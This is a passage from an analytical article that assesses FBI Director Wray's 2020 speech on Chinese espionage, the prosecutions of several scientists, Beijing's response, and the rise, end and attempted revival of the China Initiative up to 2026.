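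The FBI took a harsher view in public guidance that Kao and Tadepalli quote, warning that legitimate exchange through talent plans was "not the norm" and that the plans "usually involve undisclosed and illegal transfers". If "usually" were accurate, thousands of participants in Thousand Talents alone would have broken the law. The dozen academic prosecutions are far too few to show that, even allowing for participants outside the United States and undetected crimes.

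The worry about incentives is more reasonable. A program that pays people for the technology they can bring gives some of them a reason to steal it. In a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Tromblay (2025) argues that Thousand Talents and newer schemes have led engineers inside American firms to pass on trade secrets. Tan and the Texas scientist Shan Shi, two of Wray's examples, had applied to Thousand Talents and stolen from industry.

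### The seven scientists

| Scientist | Accusation | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongjin Tan | Copied battery research from an Oklahoma petroleum company | Trade secret theft | Guilty plea; two years in prison, $150,000 restitution |
| Shan Shi | Obtained a Houston company's secrets about syntactic foam | Conspiracy to steal trade secrets, to commit economic espionage and to launder money | Guilty of the trade secret conspiracy only; 16 months in prison |
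| Hao Zhang | Stole designs for wireless filters from two companies | Economic espionage, trade secret theft and conspiracy | Guilty of all three; 18 months in prison, $476,835 restitution |
| Qing Wang | Hid a Chinese post and grant from an American funder | False claims and wire fraud | Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021 |
| Simon Saw-Teong Ang | Hid Chinese ties from his university and funders | 59 counts of wire fraud, passport fraud and false statements | Guilty plea to one false statement; a year and a day in prison |
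| Xiao-Jiang Li | Hid at least $500,000 of income from China | False tax return | Guilty plea; one year of probation, $35,089 restitution |
| Charles Lieber | Hid his Thousand Talents contract and pay | False statements, false tax returns and unreported foreign accounts | Guilty of six counts; two days in prison, six months of home confinement, $50,000 fine |

Tan, Shi and Zhang all stole trade secrets, as Wray said, but his claim that they stole for the Chinese state is supported for only one of them.

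That one is Zhang, who, with a colleague, took secrets from the American companies Avago and Skyworks. The two became professors at Tianjin University, a state institution, and helped set up a joint venture with one of its subsidiaries to make the filters. The university knew about the secrets and guided the pair's Chinese patent applications, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*. The judge found that Zhang knew the business would benefit bodies of the Chinese state, including the university.

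Wray said that Shi had acted "on behalf of Chinese state-owned enterprises" and that China "paid to have it stolen". He did not mention that a jury had acquitted Shi in July 2019 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Convicted of Conspiracy to Commit Theft of Trade Secrets* reported the acquittal at the time.

Some evidence supported Wray's version. A company in Taizhou had sent Shi's Houston business about $3.1 million, and Shi had tried to sell the foam to a state oil company and the Chinese military. Prosecutors said the judge "made clear" at sentencing that Shi knew or intended that China would benefit (the Justice Department's *American Businessman Who Ran Houston-Based Subsidiary of Chinese Company Sentenced to Prison*). But judges can decide facts at sentencing on a lower standard of proof than a jury must apply. Wray himself told the Hudson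 audience that indictments matter because the government has to prove them "beyond a reasonable doubt", and it had failed to do that on the espionage charge against Shi.

Wray also made two mistakes about Lieber. He said the Chinese government was paying him through the "Wuhan Institute of Technology", but Lieber's contract was with Wuhan University of Technology, a different university in the same city. He described the $50,000 a month as money Lieber was receiving, when it was the most the contract allowed.

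### Were the disclosure charges a stand-in for theft?

Prosecutors did not charge Qing Wang, Ang, Li or Lieber with stealing anything. A viewer of the Hudson event seems to have noticed this pattern and asked what share of the FBI's cases against researchers involved the transfer of significant research, as opposed to problems with paperwork or money.

Wray did not give a share. He replied that prosecutors use whatever charges are "the most readily provable", sometimes to protect secret sources. He also said that hiding a relationship with the Chinese government is itself harmful. An employer or university that does not know about a Chinese contract cannot decide what to do about it.

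Wray's point about concealment is a good one, because an agency that funds research needs to know whether China is already paying for the same work and whether the scientist has time to do it. Lieber told federal agents that nobody had asked him to join Thousand Talents, although he had signed a contract, and he later caused Harvard to give the National Institutes of Health false information. That was a serious lie, whatever happened to his research. Thomas, writing for the American Institute of Physics, reports that the Justice Department made much the same argument, that scientists who hide work in China are exploiting their employers and funders.

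However, Wray also described these charges as being about "the concealment of the theft", which assumes that a theft took place. If he was right about secret sources, some defendants charged with tax crimes might be spies, but the public cannot tell them from ordinary tax cheats. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued that the Justice Department should separate research integrity cases from espionage cases and objected to treating Lieber's case as if the two belonged together, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

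Ang's case came closest to a dispute over technology. He had filed 24 patents in China under his own name or his Chinese birth name, and his university's rules gave it ownership of its professors' inventions. He told an FBI agent that he was not the inventor. Prosecutors dropped 58 counts, including all those about his grants, and kept only the one for that lie, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022).

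Disclosure charges were not always easy to prove either. Prosecutors said only that they had dropped Qing Wang's case "after a review", and they kept the right to bring it again (News 5 Cleveland's *Fed. prosecutors dismiss criminal case involving former Cleveland Clinic doctor*). WilmerHale's *DOJ's “China Initiative” Falters* lists seven failed prosecutions of researchers in the summer of 2021 and attributes the failures partly to vague disclosure rules. Universities had designed their conflict-of-interest forms to catch financial conflicts, not espionage.

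The trial of Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, showed the problem. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at a Chinese university from his employer and NASA. On the witness stand, university employees struggled to define a conflict of interest, and a handbook suggested that Hu did not have to report payments below $10,000. An FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly told the University of Tennessee that Hu might have links to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021.

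### A later conviction

A much stronger example of what Wray warned about came more than five years after the speech. In early November 2025 a federal jury in western New York convicted Ji Wang, a former scientist at the glass company Corning, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. From 2002 to 2007 he had worked on an $11.4 million project that Corning and the Pentagon's research agency funded to develop optical fibers for lasers powerful enough to shoot down drones and missiles.

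On 21 June 2016 he applied for a Thousand Talents award. Ten days later he took hundreds of the project's files, and two months after that the program selected him, according to the Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. The timing does not prove that the program asked him to steal, but he was also negotiating for tens of millions of dollars from Chinese government bodies, which would have become shareholders in his new fiber business. He told one such body in a business plan that fibers mounted on tanks could be "key to deciding victory or defeat".

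Those negotiations gave the jury direct evidence of a benefit to the Chinese state, the kind of evidence the judge found lacking in Linwei Ding's case. Law enforcement stopped Ji Wang before he could start the business. The theft took place four years before Wray's speech, and the verdict came nine years after the theft, so a count of convictions made in 2020 or 2021 would have missed this case.

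## How was the speech received, and what followed?

American outlets emphasized different parts of the speech. Axios' *FBI director says China aims to become "world's only superpower"* led with Beijing's supposed ambition, and The College Fix's *FBI director calls China theft one of the largest transfers of wealth* led with the scale of the losses. WRAL's *FBI director unleashes on China in speech*, a CNN report that the North Carolina station republished, opened with Chinese hackers targeting coronavirus research. CNN also connected the speech to the presidential campaign, in which Trump was running advertisements that called Joe Biden "China's puppet". Wray had told the Hudson audience that Chinese influence efforts were not aimed specifically at the election, though Beijing "certainly" had preferences, and he did not say which candidate it preferred.

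Wray's most striking statistic was soon misquoted. He had said that almost half of the FBI's nearly 5,000 active *counterintelligence* cases related to China. The next day, a CNN reporter in Beijing asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about his claim that almost half "of all FBI cases" did, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on July 8, 2020* (2020). The error may be the ministry's rather than the reporter's, since CNN's own story gave the correct figure of more than 2,000 investigations. *‘For real?’ China denies it poses IP threat to United States* (2020), an article in the export-control trade journal WorldECR, repeated the error a day later.

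The FBI also investigates fraud, drug gangs, violent crime and terrorism, so the altered figure would mean that China took up nearly half of all the bureau's work. The Hudson Institute, which hosted Wray, made a smaller mistake when it told its newsletter subscribers that the FBI was opening a new China-related "espionage investigation" every ten hours. Counterintelligence cases also cover other activities, such as covert influence.

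### Beijing's answer

Zhao Lijian, the foreign ministry spokesman, began his reply to CNN by asking, "You are buying FBI's words? For real?" He said that Wray and other "anti-China forces" had hijacked American foreign policy, and that American officials were telling "political lies" out of a Cold War mindset and to distract from problems at home.

Zhao then brought up the ten-hour figure himself and warned the Americans not to take China's security services for amateurs. In the original Chinese, he used a blunter idiom that literally means the services are not vegetarians. He did not explain the remark, but it sounds like a hint that China could open cases against Americans too. The English report from the state broadcaster CGTN, *China denounces FBI head's comments on cybersecurity threats*, left out the remark.

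Zhao responded in most detail to Wray's remarks on Fox Hunt. He said that China was bringing back fugitives to uphold the law, that many countries had cooperated, and that Wray seemed to want the United States to become a safe haven for criminals. This defended the campaign's aim, but Wray had mostly objected to its methods. Zhao did not deny that an emissary had delivered the message Wray described, to return to China or commit suicide, or say that Washington had agreed to Chinese operations on US soil. WRAL noted 2015 reports that the Obama administration had warned Beijing against sending officers to the United States to search for people.

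He also did not mention the Equifax, Anthem and personnel office hacks, the talent programs, the scientists convicted of stealing trade secrets, or the attempts to steal pandemic research. The reporter had not asked about these, so his silence is not an admission. But calling the whole speech lies does not rebut any of it, especially since American courts had already convicted some of the people Wray named.

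Later in the briefing a Bloomberg reporter asked about American claims that TikTok was giving user data to the Chinese government. Zhao called them groundless and said Beijing always tells Chinese companies to obey the law abroad. He did not address Wray's point that Chinese law can force companies to hand over data.

### Was it an election speech?

Three weeks later David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, advised Beijing against responding as Zhao had. In *Parsing the Trump Administration's Broadside Against China*, Shambaugh (2020) wrote that Chinese officials should "reflect seriously" on the charges in the administration's speeches and not dismiss them as Cold War thinking. He suggested a point-by-point reply and a list of the American behavior that China found offensive, though he was sure Beijing would never produce the reply.

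Shambaugh argued that the charges reflected a view of China held by many people in Washington, including in Congress, and that this view mattered "even if not entirely accurate". He also thought the speeches proved that the administration wanted a new Cold War. His advice fits Wray's speech better than the others, because Wray named people and incidents that Beijing could have answered one at a time. Pompeo's claim that Xi Jinping believes in a bankrupt ideology is much harder to answer with facts.

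Stephen Roach, a Yale economist and former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, was far more hostile. His CNN column, *America's Gang of Four has spoken, but it doesn't understand US-China reality* (Roach, 2020), gave O'Brien, Wray, Barr and Pompeo the name of the radical faction that Chinese leaders arrested after Mao's death. In *Economist denounces anti-China 'Gang of Four'*, Ji and Dong (2020) quote him calling their arguments "largely specious" and "devoid of fact-based analytics". He told the two reporters, from the state-owned China Daily, that the speeches were meant to distract from Trump's poor handling of the pandemic and of racial tension. He added that all four men were lawyers who lacked the background to judge the economics of trade.

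Little of this criticism applies to Wray. Roach mentioned him only as the speaker who dealt with espionage, and being a lawyer did not make Wray less able to describe crimes. The charge that the speeches lacked facts is also too strong for Wray's, which cited several convictions. Roach would have been right to complain, though, that nobody outside the FBI could check the speech's main statistics.

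Nick Bisley, an Australian scholar of international relations, made the election argument more carefully for the Lowy Institute (2020), a think tank in Sydney. He wrote that the administration had "clearly decided" to make attacking China central to Trump's re-election, but that it also wanted to signal to Beijing and American allies that it would push back harder. He doubted this would work, partly because Trump had treated Xi gently for years and signed a weak trade deal with China in January. Bisley was writing mainly about Pompeo and never mentioned Wray's speech.

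The election probably explains why four senior officials spoke within a month, but it is a weaker explanation for what Wray said, since he had already said most of it in February. In *From Competition to Confrontation with China*, the defense analyst Anthony Cordesman called Wray's speech tightly written and relatively limited in its broad accusations, and thought the series grew steadily more confrontational through Pompeo's closing speech. He wanted the charges checked against public sources as much as possible.

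Glaser and Flaherty (2020), in *US-China Relations in Free Fall*, judged that by the end of the summer the administration increasingly appeared to want an end to Communist Party rule. Wray had not called for anything like that. They also reported that Washington ordered China to close its Houston consulate on 21 July, citing espionage and influence activities, and that Beijing closed the American consulate in Chengdu in return. The Houston order came two weeks after Wray's speech and concerned the same subject, but they did not attribute it to the speech.

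### "Whole-of-society"

By the time of the speech, Asian American groups had been objecting to Wray's language for more than two years. At a Senate hearing in February 2018, Marco Rubio asked him about the risk from Chinese students, particularly those in advanced science and mathematics programs. Wray replied that almost every FBI field office was seeing professors, scientists and students collect information for China, in "basically every discipline". According to The Daily Beast's *FBI Director's Shock Claim*, he said the FBI was trying to view China as "not just a whole of government threat, but a whole-of-society threat", and that this would take a whole-of-society response.

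Calling a whole society a threat implies that each of its members is one, including graduate students in the United States. John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, said the country could not have "every Chinese student or scientist assumed guilty until proven innocent". Fourteen organizations wrote to Wray asking for a meeting and warning of racial profiling and wrongful prosecutions.

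Wray defended himself in an interview with NBC News, saying the FBI did not open investigations because of race, ethnicity or national origin, but that its economic espionage cases kept "leading back to China". HuffPost's *FBI Director Defends Remarks That Chinese People In U.S. Pose Threats* quotes Yang as calling this a "useful clarification, but it is inadequate". Yang wanted the FBI to consult civil rights groups about keeping bias out of its investigations, and said Wray had not yet answered the request to meet.

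At Hudson, Wray said his warning was not about the Chinese people or Chinese Americans, and he described a "whole-of-state" effort by China instead of a whole-of-society threat. Axios noted the change, and also that he still wanted a whole-of-society response from Americans.

This answered the objection to his wording, but not the concern about how investigations might work in practice. In a whole-of-society response, deans, laboratory managers and personnel departments are expected to look out for spies, and some of them, being untrained, will judge people by their names and passports. Wray could have reduced that risk by describing the conduct that should worry a university, such as copying files before leaving a job, and by explaining how the FBI checked its own cases for bias.

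These objections came before the Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018. Later critics of that program mostly objected to its prosecutions rather than to anything Wray said at Hudson.

### The Fox Hunt charges and the end of the China Initiative

In October 2020 Wray and two prosecutors announced charges against eight people accused of acting as illegal agents of China, as the Department of Justice's *Operation Fox Hunt Virtual Press Conference* describes. Prosecutors said the group had harassed a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to make him go home. One man left a note at the official's house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he returned to China and spent ten years in prison. In June 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three of the defendants.

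The case supports Wray's account of Fox Hunt's methods more clearly than his account of its targets. Beijing accused the former official of taking bribes, and he was not a well-known dissident. The harassment began years before the Hudson speech, so the speech does not appear to have prompted the investigation.

Wray repeated his warning on 31 January 2022, saying that no country presented "a broader, more severe threat" to American innovation and economic security, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Chinese Threat Is Real* (2022). Three weeks later Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Justice Department's China Initiative after a review. Olsen said he had not found that bias drove the prosecutions, but that by grouping the cases under one country's name, the department had fed a belief that it held people with ties to China to a different standard.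 He also wanted a strategy that covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Olsen changed more than the name. His division would now look harder at whether a researcher had meant to deceive, whether the false statement mattered, and whether the case had any real connection to national or economic security. Several of the failed prosecutions of academics would have had trouble meeting these criteria. The FBI could still investigate Chinese espionage as before.

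By then many scientists of Chinese descent were frightened. Xie, Lin and Li surveyed about 1,300 of them at American universities for a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and 42 percent said they were afraid to conduct research. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond. The researchers also used the addresses on scientific papers to track departures from the country. According to Zhang's 2026 commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, *重启“中国行动计划”？* ("Restarting the 'China Initiative'?"), departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent left in 2021.

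The newspaper had reason to favor these figures, but they come from American universities. They don't show that the initiative caused the whole increase, because the pandemic, tighter American visa rules and better-funded Chinese laboratories could also have contributed. The survey makes it likely that fear of prosecution played some part.

### Attempts to bring it back

In 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee tried to revive the China Initiative through the Justice Department's annual spending bill. In the report accompanying the bill, they called ending the initiative "deeply irresponsible" and directed the department to set up an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence in business and academia. Such reports are not law, but agencies usually follow them. The committee approved the package 34 to 28 that September, according to *House drops effort to revive China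 Initiative* (Samson, 2026).

Democrats led by Chu and Hirono (2025) asked the committee leaders of both chambers to remove the passage. They pointed out that the Justice Department had never explained how it decided which cases belonged to the initiative, and had always brought criminal charges where a civil penalty might have been enough. They also noted that Congress had rejected similar language in each of the two previous years.

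On 8 January 2026 the committee's chairman, Tom Cole, who had defended the passage, brought the final bill to the House floor, according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The bill no longer contained the passage. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) calls this a "direct result" of a campaign by more than 1,000 academics and over 80 organizations. The campaign may well have helped, but advocacy groups are not the best judges of their own influence, and the two earlier attempts had also failed.

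Some lawyers think the program has returned without its name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told an online panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges (Seth, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, 2026). Fisher said the government now relied more on civil suits, canceled visas and questioning at the border, which Zhang described as quieter but more effective than prosecutions. Fisher represents people under investigation, so he is well placed to notice a change but not to measure it. Quieter methods are also harder for outsiders to check, because a scientist who loses a visa may never learn why, whereas a prosecutor has to defend a weak case in court.

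### The June 2026 hearing

Two days after that panel, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on economic espionage. According to the hearing transcript, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), the former defense intelligence official David Shedd cited Wray when he called China's campaign the largest transfer of wealth and knowledge in history, and Shedd put it at about $600 billion a year.

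At Hudson, Wray had said "one of the largest" and declined to give a number. Greg Stanton, a Democratic congressman speaking at the same hearing as Shedd, cited an FBI estimate that counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets together cost $225 billion to $600 billion a year. A figure like Shedd's could have come from that estimate, but Shedd had treated the full $600 billion as Chinese theft.

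The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the American response must reflect "the same whole-of-society approach that the CCP employs", which was close to Wray's wording in 2018. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, agreed that Chinese theft was "undisputed" but called the China Initiative an "awful thing" that had harassed Chinese American scientists. Moolenaar said he fully agreed that policy should distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese Americans.

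The agreement soon ended when Khanna confronted another witness, Michael Lucci, who runs a group that advises states on foreign threats, over a social media post. In it, Lucci had written "Denaturalize them all" about 1.5 million "Chinese Americans" born on the American island of Saipan and raised in China. Khanna called him a racist. Lucci replied that his wife and children were of Chinese descent and that he meant only people with almost no connection to the United States.

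Yang, testifying eight years after he first criticized Wray, accepted that the threat was real and asked for investigations based on "conduct, not ancestry". He praised a directive, begun by Trump and carried through by Biden, to standardize the forms researchers use to disclose foreign ties. Clearer forms would reduce honest mistakes and leave fewer excuses for scientists who hide their ties.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, then asked Shedd whether suspicion of one ethnic group made investigators look in the wrong places. He said that many of China's spies had not been Chinese, including some at the CIA, and that the appearance of racial profiling helped Beijing's propaganda. But he added that Chinese intelligence puts the most pressure on the people it can most easily reach, who are often Chinese Americans, and that "it has to be looked at that way".
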